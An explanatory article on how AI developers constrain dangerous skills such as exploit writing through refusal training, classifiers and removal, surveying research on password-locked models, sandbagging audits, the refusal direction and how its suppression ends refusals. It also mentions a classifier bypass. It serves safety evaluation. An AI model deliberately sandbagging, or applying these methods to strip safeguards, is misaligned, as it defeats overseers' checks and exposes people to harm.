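# Constraining how an AI model uses a skill without changing the skill

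## What a skill is and what it means to constrain its use

Large language models learn most of their skills from text and code, and some of what they learn is dangerous if misused. Developers mostly deal with this by training the model to refuse certain requests. This changes the model's behaviour by teaching it when to withhold a skill, but leaves the weights that carry the skill largely unchanged. Alternatively, developers can remove the skill from the model or prevent the model from learning it in the first place.

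Software security shows why developers so often choose refusal. A model that understands code well enough to repair it can usually also find flaws in it, and if it finds one, it may be able to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Developers want the repairs and most of the flaw-finding, but they don't want the model to give exploits to strangers. They might therefore train it to refuse to write exploits, even though it would still be able to.

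Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells something close to that. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Mythos, which organisations have to apply for, has looser safeguards and rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's own test. Fable is on general sale and has the same skill in its weights, but its safeguards block exploit generation and penetration testing (staged attacks that check a system's defences).

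### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, which is how a model can connect a variable on line 40 of a program with its declaration on line 3. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) then works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

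h ← h + Attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

Researchers call this running vector h the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, and starts again with that token added to the text.

A model's weights are the numbers inside its blocks, and they are the same for every input. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers it computes afresh for each input. Some methods of constraining a model change the weights, and others change only the activations.

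Training has two stages, starting with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the resulting model as having broad capabilities but no built-in safety protocols. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further. It commonly includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers and good refusals, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of output people prefer.

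### What it takes to have a skill

Whether a model that refuses to write exploits still has the skill of writing them depends on what it means to have a skill. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin start from the philosophy of human abilities and propose a conditional analysis. A model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and the analysis doesn't assume that the model has a will. A model "tries" to do a task, in this sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the model is directed at that task.

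They propose a test for this. Suppose a model outputs 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, then changing 23 to 24 should change the output, and rewording the question should not. A model instructed to always output 57 also gets the sum right, but its answer doesn't change when the numbers do.

The same test applies to exploits. If an evaluator moves the flaw to another part of the program, a genuine attempt should target it there, and if the evaluator only rephrases the request, the attempt should still target the same flaw. A refusal that reads the same whatever the code contains is not an attempt. Harding and Sharadin would have evaluators discard such outputs and score only the attempts, using whatever prompt format and settings suit the model best. A model that refuses 99 requests and writes a working exploit on the hundredth has succeeded in its only attempt, so it would be wrong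 to say it has "1% of the skill". One success is still thin evidence, and they warn against strong claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of requests.

Their analysis also guards against giving a model too much credit. Anthropic's 1,829 flaws were already public, so a model could in principle recognise some from its training text, which makes new bugs better evidence that it can find flaws. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures across their scanning campaigns.

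Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, define a capability by what is inside the network. They split an input x into a part that identifies the task and a part x_d that holds the data. A capability C is a function f_C from the data to the right answers. A model M with L layers has C if, for every input in a stated range, there is some layer l ≤ L at which

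Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

Read_l is a linear readout, so it only takes weighted sums of the activations at layer l and has little scope to solve the task itself. The stated range also matters because an 8-bit adder, for example, can add only numbers that fit into 8 bits and produces a well-formed wrong answer for larger ones. Jain and colleagues present the definition as an idealisation, built for the small synthetic tasks they used to study what fine-tuning changes.

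Suppose someone asks the refusing model whether a function contains a flaw, and it declines to answer. On Jain and colleagues' definition, the model still has the skill if a readout trained on its activations can recover the correct answer at some middle layer across the whole range of test programs. This is an advantage over the conditional analysis, which requires someone to find conditions in which the model tries. Failing to find them is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

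The readout works much less well for exploits. An exploit is a program that the model writes token by token, perhaps over several failed runs, and no single layer holds all of it. A network can also carry information that its later layers never use. And if the refusal sets in early, the model may not compute the answer on that prompt, so the readout would miss an exploit that a reworded request would bring out. For long, open-ended tasks, the conditional analysis seems to be the better guide, with linear readouts as supporting evidence about the short-answer parts, such as spotting the flaw.

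A skill, or capability, is a type of task that the model would reliably do well if set to do it, whether or not it normally does. A disposition is a trained tendency to use or withhold a skill in certain circumstances. A behavioural constraint is a change that makes a model withhold a skill it still has. Capability removal is a change after which the model no longer has the skill and cannot easily regain it.

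The words "cannot cheaply regain it" address a case that Harding and Sharadin find awkward. Suppose RLHF worked perfectly, and no prompt could get the model to try. Most people would say that the ability had gone, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a real probability of producing it. This settles the matter for someone who can only prompt the model, but much less so for someone who can retrain it. Harding and Sharadin note that if a little fine-tuning brings out a skill, this is indirect evidence that the model already had it, and they suggest measuring how hard a skill is to elicit by the amount of computing required.

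### Cannot, does not, or blocked from outside

A user who asks for an exploit and does not get one usually has no way to tell why.

A model that finds a flaw but writes no exploit for it may be unable to write one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, warns against conflating finding flaws with exploiting them, and Claude Opus 5 illustrates the difference. Anthropic deliberately gave this model no training aimed at cyber tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that in the company's tests, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5, but produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5. The inability is a matter of degree, since Opus 5 did produce some exploits. Withholding the training also did not hold back the model's ability to find flaws, which Anthropic attributes to general gains in capability.

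Or the model can write the exploit but has a trained disposition not to. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. If a modest amount of further training turns refusals into competent answers, the skill was probably present before. GPT-5.4-Cyber is imperfect evidence of this, though, because OpenAI also gave it some new capabilities, including analyzing compiled software without its source code.

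A system outside the model can also constrain its use of a skill. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs. When they block a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.2, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Harding and Sharadin discuss an idealised filter of this kind that never errs. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability, while the combination of model and filter lacks it. Borrowing a term from philosophy, they call the model's ability "masked".

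More than one of these causes can apply to the same product. Opus 5 is weak at exploits, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also blocks exploit generation in it. To find out which cause is responsible, an evaluator has to test them one at a time by switching off the filter, then trying other prompts, then fine-tuning. It is reasonable to conclude that the model cannot do the task only if it still fails after all three steps.

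The Frontier Model Forum sorts developers' safety measures along similar lines. Capability limitation aims to keep a model from having harmful knowledge or abilities. Its methods include filtering the training data, unlearning (training a finished model to lose specified knowledge), and distilling a large model into a narrower one. Behavioural alignment uses refusal examples, RLHF and related methods to shape how a model responds. The Forum says current safety training changes "surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities". Detection systems and access controls, such as classifiers and identity checks, work from outside the model. A further category covers helping other defenders, for example by sharing information about threats.

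Developers combine reducing a skill with constraining its use. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, and also released the model with safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests.

The Forum classifies measures by their aim, which they do not always achieve. It lists unlearning under capability limitation but notes that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore what the model had "unlearned". When that happens, the developer meant to remove a skill but only imposed a behavioural constraint.

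### Two meanings of "unchanged"

A developer who says that a safety measure leaves the skill unchanged can mean that the measure doesn't alter the model's weights or that the model performs as well as before on permitted uses, and either can be true without the other.

A classifier that runs outside the model doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still make the product worse for legitimate work. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. More recently, Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Refusal training, by contrast, changes the weights, but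 the model may write ordinary code just as well afterwards.

### A toy model of refusal

A very simple model helps to keep the parts separate. Let s(x) be the answer that a frozen skill gives to a request x. Let g(x) be a harm score, and let τ be a threshold. The system then follows one rule:

- if g(x) ≤ τ, output s(x)
- if g(x) > τ, refuse

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a request to fix a known bug scores 0.1, and a request for a working exploit scores 0.9. Any threshold τ between those two scores handles both requests correctly. But real scores overlap, with some harmless requests at 0.7 and some harmful ones at 0.4. A developer who lowers τ to catch more of the harmful requests will also refuse more of the harmless ones, a problem called over-refusal.

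Fable 5's classifiers come close to this in practice. Anthropic trains them to distinguish four categories of request: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It deliberately blocks many low-risk dual-use requests as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which corresponds to a lower τ in the toy model.

The rule can fail in three ways. First, the score can miss a harmful request, leaving g(x) below τ. Amazon's researchers got past the classifiers this way, using prompts that led Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The damage was small. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and it places the episode inside the safety margin. Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests exploits the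 same weakness, since g scores one request at a time.

The system can also fail to refuse when the score is right. This is unlikely with an outside classifier, because ordinary software carries out the "if" in the rule. A model trained to refuse has to learn the "if" as well. Recognising harm and starting to refuse are separate events inside the network, and a prompt or an intervention can break the link between them.

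Finally, someone can change the rule itself, either by raising τ or by deleting the rule and running s(x) directly. OpenAI raised τ for vetted customers when it fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anyone else who can train the model can do the same.

Removal, unlike a constraint, changes s itself. If s(x) is no longer a working exploit, a missed score or a deleted rule exposes nothing of value. The toy model makes the constraint look better than it is in one respect, because it keeps s, g and the rule separate. When refusal comes from training, all three share the same weights, and a change meant for one can disturb the others.

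### Reliable for whom

Whether a constraint is reliable depends on who is using the model. OpenAI similarly says that cyber risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as on the model.

Ordinary users don't look for gaps in the constraint, so its reliability for them is measured by two error rates on typical requests: how often the model gives harmful help and how often it refuses something harmless.

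An average error rate is a poor measure of protection against adversarial users, because they choose x to suit themselves. A rule that errs once in 10,000 requests is excellent for the general public but protects poorly against someone who can automate 100,000 attempts and then publish the prompt that worked. A more useful measure is how much effort a successful attack takes and what the attacker gains. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past its safeguards, and says it tries to make them expensive. Its draft scale grades jailbreaks by how far they take the attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they need, and how easily others could find them. A jailbreak that exposed Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 if no other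 tool could then find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

People who have a model's weights can get around constraints on a skill without a clever prompt. They can run the model without an outside classifier. A trained refusal is part of the weights, but they can train the model further, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the refusal.

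## What safety training leaves in place

If a little fine-tuning gets a model to write exploits it used to refuse to write, the model probably had the skill all along. Researchers have tested this more directly by building models whose skills they know exactly, training them to stop using a skill, and then checking what remains of it inside the model.

### The wrapper account

Jain and colleagues, who define a capability by what a linear readout can recover from a network's layers, began this line of work in 2023. They considered three things that fine-tuning might do to an unwanted skill. It might delete the skill, it might strengthen a different skill that takes over, or it might leave the skill alone and add a small transformation on top. They call such a transformation a wrapper. If f is the function that the skill computes and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g∘f, which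 means f first and then g on the result. (The letter g stands for the wrapper here, and no longer for a harm score.)

For their simplest models they used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so they knew from the start what the model could do and how it did it. One program counted how often the letter a occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count b instead, using strings that always contained q more b's than a's, where q was a constant.

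Suppose q = 1. For the string aabbbc, the old skill gives f = 2, and the wrapper g(n) = n + 1 turns this into 3, the correct number of b's. For aaaab, the same computation gives 5, although there is only one b. A model can therefore get every training example right without learning to count b's, and its errors appear only when the correlation breaks. The attention patterns of the fine-tuned models fit this explanation, since models fine-tuned at a small learning rate (the size of each training step) kept attending to the a's.

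A compiled skill is artificial, so Jain and colleagues also trained small transformers on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols into longer strings. The models learned to count a's, b's and c's, among other tasks, and were then fine-tuned on counting b's alone. If only one in a thousand counting examples in pretraining involved counting b's, the fine-tuned models did well only on strings where the correlation held. With enough such examples in pretraining, they mostly counted the b's instead of using the shortcut.

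The researchers tested whether the skill of counting a's had survived fine-tuning by deleting the neurons that most suppressed performance on that task. In models fine-tuned at a small learning rate with little earlier practice on b, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill while performance on the new task fell. Linear probes, which are readouts trained on the activations of each block, could still recover the number of a's in most settings. Their accuracy dropped when a larger learning rate was combined with little practice on b, so fine-tuning did some damage in that case.

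They also retrained the models on the original task after fine-tuning them on the new one for 10,000 iterations. Models that had learned to count b's in pretraining could count a's again within 100 to 1,000 iterations. Those that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had started out counting b's needed 4,500 iterations to learn to count a's, and did so only at the larger learning rate. The first group was much faster than the comparison model, but the shortcut group was only modestly faster, even though its original skill is supposed to be intact.

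In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues taught language models to write short, simple English stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. One fine-tuning procedure reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same rate as in a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 iterations of retraining, twists were back in 44% or 56% of stories, depending on the earlier learning rate, against 31% for the control. After 300 iterations, the figures were 81% and 69%, against 44%. The control had caught up by 3,000 iterations, so having had the skill before only made learning it faster. The other procedures are weaker evidence because they left twists in 31% to 69% of stories before retraining.

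### From counting to refusing

None of these models refuses anything. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to safety training. Their synthetic inputs combine a task with something to perform it on, because often only the combination is harmful. For example, designing a bicycle and explaining the history of bombs are harmless, but designing a bomb is not. They trained small models to carry out the safe combinations and to output a fixed "null" token for the unsafe ones.

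In a comparison of three safety training methods, each changed the weights of the MLP blocks only slightly, and the change mainly affected unsafe inputs. It moved the activations for these inputs towards the null space of the weights. The null space of a matrix W is the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0, so any part of an activation that lies there has no effect on the block's output. The blocks processed safe inputs much as before. Similar experiments on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters supported this explanation.

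In the counting example, the model finishes computing f and then adjusts the result. With safety training, a change that cancels part of the activation in the middle of the network can stop the skill from running at all on a refused prompt, so a probe can miss a skill that is still in the weights.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long the skill lasts if training continues. They trained transformers on a grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, six in the main experiment, and then fine-tuned them on strings that used only three of the six. The share of "deleted" expansions in the models' output quickly fell from one half to almost zero. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the input, the models still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones. This lasted for orders of magnitude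 more training steps before the internal representation decayed.

Luo and colleagues trace this to two kinds of change in the weights. A steady training signal pushes each weight in the same direction at every step, while random variation between batches of data pushes it back and forth. With learning rate η and t steps, the distance a weight travels is roughly

- η × t under a steady push
- η × √t under random pushes

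The number of steps needed to suppress the behaviour is therefore proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the number needed to lose the representation is proportional to 1/η². Dividing the learning rate by 10 means that suppression takes 10 times as many steps and losing the representation takes 100 times as many. The measured curves followed this pattern at three learning rates. The pattern would also help explain why Jain and colleagues saw more damage at their larger learning rate.

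Luo and colleagues found the same separation in a small model trained on English and French text and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps of fine-tuning. It recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it soon after that, but relearned it much less readily after roughly 100 steps. They found similar results in code models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but only in limited cases.

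Ordinary fine-tuning can thus delete a skill if it goes on long enough. But it is a poor way to remove a dangerous skill, because random drift would presumably also weaken other skills that the fine-tuning data doesn't exercise. Luo and colleagues also found that penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights could delay or prevent the loss of the skill.

### Password-locked models

When retraining brings a skill back, it is often hard to tell whether the training uncovered the skill or taught it again. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding skills on purpose. A password-locked model does a task well only if the prompt contains a certain password.

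To build a password-locked model, the researchers collect answers to the same problems from a strong model and a weak one. They then train a capable model to imitate the strong answers when the password is present and the weak answers when it is absent. For programming, they locked a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters so that without the password it wrote code like Pythia-1B, a much smaller and weaker model. The locked model's performance with the password proves that the skill is still there. It also sets a ceiling for judging methods of elicitation, which are attempts to bring out a skill that the model doesn't show by default.

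Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to unlock the models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so this is strong evidence that the training uncovered a skill the model already had. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

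Unlocking one subject also unlocked others, in some cases even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a domain that the researchers had never locked helped little, though. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got the problems wrong, performance stayed below the ceiling however many the researchers used.

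Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score answers. The model makes attempts and training reinforces the correct ones, so the model must produce some correct answers while still locked. If one attempt in 10 succeeds, there is plenty to reinforce, but if only one in 100,000 does, the training may never get started. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and at criticising code, where the weak model had some success. They did worse on mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so poor at it that a model imitating it rarely found a good solution. When they locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reinforce. Their set-up also somewhat favoured the method, because they had trained the weak models to attempt the tasks.

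Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the lock was easy to remove only because they had added it by fine-tuning. On the wrapper account, fine-tuning makes shallow changes, so a little more of it should undo them. The researchers trained very small transformers (18 million parameters) from scratch, with the lock already in the data, to apply a sequence of simple functions to a row of digits. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models with a fine-tuned lock, but the total was still small.

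These models also differ from ordinary ones in other ways. The researchers trained most of them to be especially good at the skill before hiding it, which may have made the skill easier to bring out. A password is also a very simple condition, whereas a model might withhold a skill for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways.

### Larger models and better locks

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested the method on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. One team trained models to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those models. Different prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden performance, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored all of it.

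On a set of hacking challenges, the password improved one model's score by 13 percentage points, but training on a single example improved it by about 35. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of two models with no hidden abilities by about 10 points on some tests. A score after fine-tuning can therefore overstate a model's hidden ability, even when the training set is a single example. Taylor and colleagues add that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

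Le, Tan and Williams-King avoid that problem in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) by leaving the weights unchanged. In eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, they set one component of the activations at a few layers to its typical value in the unlocked state. They used the same value for every question, so it could not carry information about the answers. This closed 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

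When Le and colleagues moved the value gradually in one model, accuracy stayed low until they were about 60% of the way to the unlocked value, then rose sharply. The lock in that model has a threshold, and the skill works normally past it. They had less success elsewhere. They recovered only 44% of the gap in a Gemma model that another group had locked, and their results on writing code varied from model to model.

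Fine-tuning sometimes fails to recover a hidden skill. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports tests on two password-locked Mistral models. Full fine-tuning brought their accuracy to 28% and 18% on average, and training a small set of added weights brought it to 39% and 21%. Five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, brought it to 58% and 51%. This is the reverse of what Taylor and colleagues found, and it means that an evaluator can't conclude from one failed round of fine-tuning that a skill is gone.

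### Whether skills have a location

Calling a skill intact suggests that it sits in parts of the network that safety training didn't touch. Some skills do depend on surprisingly few parts. Each attention block contains multiple heads, separate units that each pass information between positions in their own way. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that matter most to a given skill by setting heads' outputs to zero. Testing every head in turn can take thousands of runs, so they switched off random groups of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and used a regression that favours sparse answers to identify the heads responsible. This took 100 to 200 runs.

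The table shows some of the accuracy losses, in percentage points, that Bair and colleagues measured after switching off the five most important heads for a skill.

| Model | Skill | Loss on that skill | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 40.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Writing code | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Writing code | 49.0 | 1.8 |
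| Llama 3.1 8B | Swearing | 80.0 | 0.5 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, two of the 1,024 heads accounted for most of the loss in mathematics. Earlier research had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Both are essential to arithmetic, but they don't contain the skill. When Bair and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the important heads and switching off most of the others, the model performed poorly.

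Many skills also depend on the same parts of a model. Bair and colleagues found a few "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers. Switching off one in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on general tests, and the model began to repeat itself. *SCALPEL* (2026) reports a similar contrast between narrow and broad skills in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. An edit aimed at translation cut accuracy on that task from 82.5% to 57.5% but left the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, at about 11. An edit aimed at general language generation raised perplexity from 11 to 51.

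Dangerous knowledge seems harder to locate than arithmetic. Bair and colleagues tried WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B they found only weak localisation, and no method lowered the score much. In smaller Llama models, switching off a single attention head reduced scores on both WMDP and MMLU to chance. The head probably handles multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject, but the WMDP score alone might have suggested that the model had lost its hazardous knowledge.

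The phrase "untouched parts" is misleading because safety training may alter a component that refusing and programming both depend on. A component whose own weights haven't changed can also behave differently, because it works on activations from other parts of the network. Similarly, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that freezing the parameters most closely tied to safe behaviour was not enough to preserve that behaviour during later fine-tuning. The model's ability to perform a skill under the right conditions is therefore more reliable evidence that the skill is intact than unchanged weights are.

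### When safety tuning lowers ability

Safety training sometimes makes a model worse at harmless tasks. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to refuse unsafe requests. Scores on MMLU fell from 71.2% to 56.7% for Gemma 2 9B and from 62.9% to 57.4% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 69.0% to 67.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's loss of almost 15 points would be hard to explain if the training affected only its responses to unsafe requests.

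Some of the apparent loss may be over-refusal. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama's share of correct answers fell by about 15 percentage points after safety tuning. Its share of refusals rose by the same amount, and its share of wrong answers hardly changed. This is consistent with the model still knowing many of the answers but no longer giving them, though the totals don't show which questions it began to refuse.

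The loss also depended on earlier training. Son and colleagues first taught other copies of the models to decline questions they couldn't answer, then gave them the same kind of safety tuning. After both steps, Gemma scored 69.6% on MMLU, close to its original score. This version refused unsafe requests at least as often as the copy that had lost almost 15 points, and on one test it refused 32% of harmless requests, compared with 80% for that copy.

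## How a model gets from recognising harm to refusing

Son and colleagues' safety-tuned Gemma may have refused harmless requests because it misclassified them as harmful, or it may have refused them despite representing them as harmless. The refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these faults, which arise at different steps in the process of refusing. When someone asks for a working exploit, the model's activations first represent the request as harmful. A decision to refuse then forms, and the late layers turn it into words such as "I'm sorry".

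### The refusal direction

The decision to refuse leaves a surprisingly simple trace in the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

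r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Here μ_harmful is the mean activation over the harmful instructions at a given layer and token position, and μ_harmless is the mean over the harmless ones. The vector r is the refusal direction.

Two coordinates are enough for an example. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so r = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). To find how far an activation lies along this direction, multiply the matching coordinates and add the results:

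- harmful mean: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8
- harmless mean: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8
- a new request with activation (4, 3): 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8

The new request lies slightly nearer to the harmless mean.

Arditi and colleagues had many candidate vectors, because each layer and position gives its own r. They considered only positions after the instruction, where the chat format adds fixed tokens that end the user's turn and begin the model's. Using a separate set of instructions, they then picked the vector that controlled refusal best and disturbed other behaviour least. Adding this vector to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Suppressing the direction largely ended refusal and left the models' other abilities nearly intact. The main exception was a small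 but consistent drop on TruthfulQA. That test includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

The direction therefore helps to cause refusals, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their definition can't distinguish these, because the harmful requests in their sample were also the ones that the models refused. If the first coordinate in the example tracked harm and the second tracked the decision to refuse, the vector (3, 4) would mix the two. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts refused requests with answered ones, which better fits the name "refusal direction", but the same problem remains if nearly all the refused requests are harmful. Separating the two signals requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

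### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected requests of both kinds for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat format's fixed tokens. The model has read the full request by the time it reaches either token.

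Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by how harmful the request was, so harmful requests that the model answered lay near harmful ones it refused. Activations at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, so harmful requests that it answered lay near harmless ones that it answered.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also raises another possible explanation, that the later position may encode harmfulness too and the model may simply misjudge some requests. To test this, Zhao and colleagues derived a harm direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. They added a question to harmless instructions asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them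 along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Without the added question, either push made the model refuse.

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harm direction does more than trigger refusals, since a refusal is unlikely to begin with that word. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because pushing the model towards refusing might make "No" more likely however the model judges the request.

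Harm directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. This would make sense if the model recognised many kinds of harm separately and sent them all to a shared refusal mechanism. Arditi and colleagues found a likely part of the connection between recognition and refusal in Qwen 1.8B. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt normally attended to the instruction, where the harmful content is.

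The harm signal matters most partway through the network. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments that suppressed the signal at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Suppressing it near the layer where it was rising most steeply reduced refusals substantially, but suppressing it at layer 4 or layer 30 reduced them by only 5 to 8 percentage points. By layer 30, close to the output, the decision to refuse has probably already formed.

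Because the two signals are separate, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Some jailbreaks work by weakening only the refusal signal. Developers can also use the separation to detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, classifies a request by the cluster its activations fall into. On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen 2's refusals, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that ties the harm and refusal directions more closely together, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusing.

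### One direction or many

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A request may be incomplete, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of requests, using Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The cosine similarity between two of these directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes, but only 0.13 between those for general safety refusals and for incomplete requests.

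Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. On 200 test prompts, strong pushes made Gemma refuse at least 98% of the harmful requests and at least 88% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. The refusals differed most in their wording. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human.

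To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each set of requests, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features at a given layer by how much more often they fired on refusals, and kept the top 1,000. All 11 sets shared 591 of these top features at layer 9 and 421 at layer 31. They suggest that the shared features control whether the model refuses, while more specialised ones shape how it refuses.

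The evidence for a single shared switch is weaker than the steering results suggest. Differences between directions are hard to see when steering makes a model refuse almost everything, but they appeared when the researchers suppressed the directions instead. In Gemma, suppressing directions from harm-related sets left few or no refusals, while suppressing directions from the other sets left the model refusing 34% to 45% of harmful requests, compared with 50% before suppression. Llama still refused at least 35% in every case, perhaps because it has redundant routes to a refusal.

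In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably turn it on and off, beyond which adding more helps little. They tried one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B.

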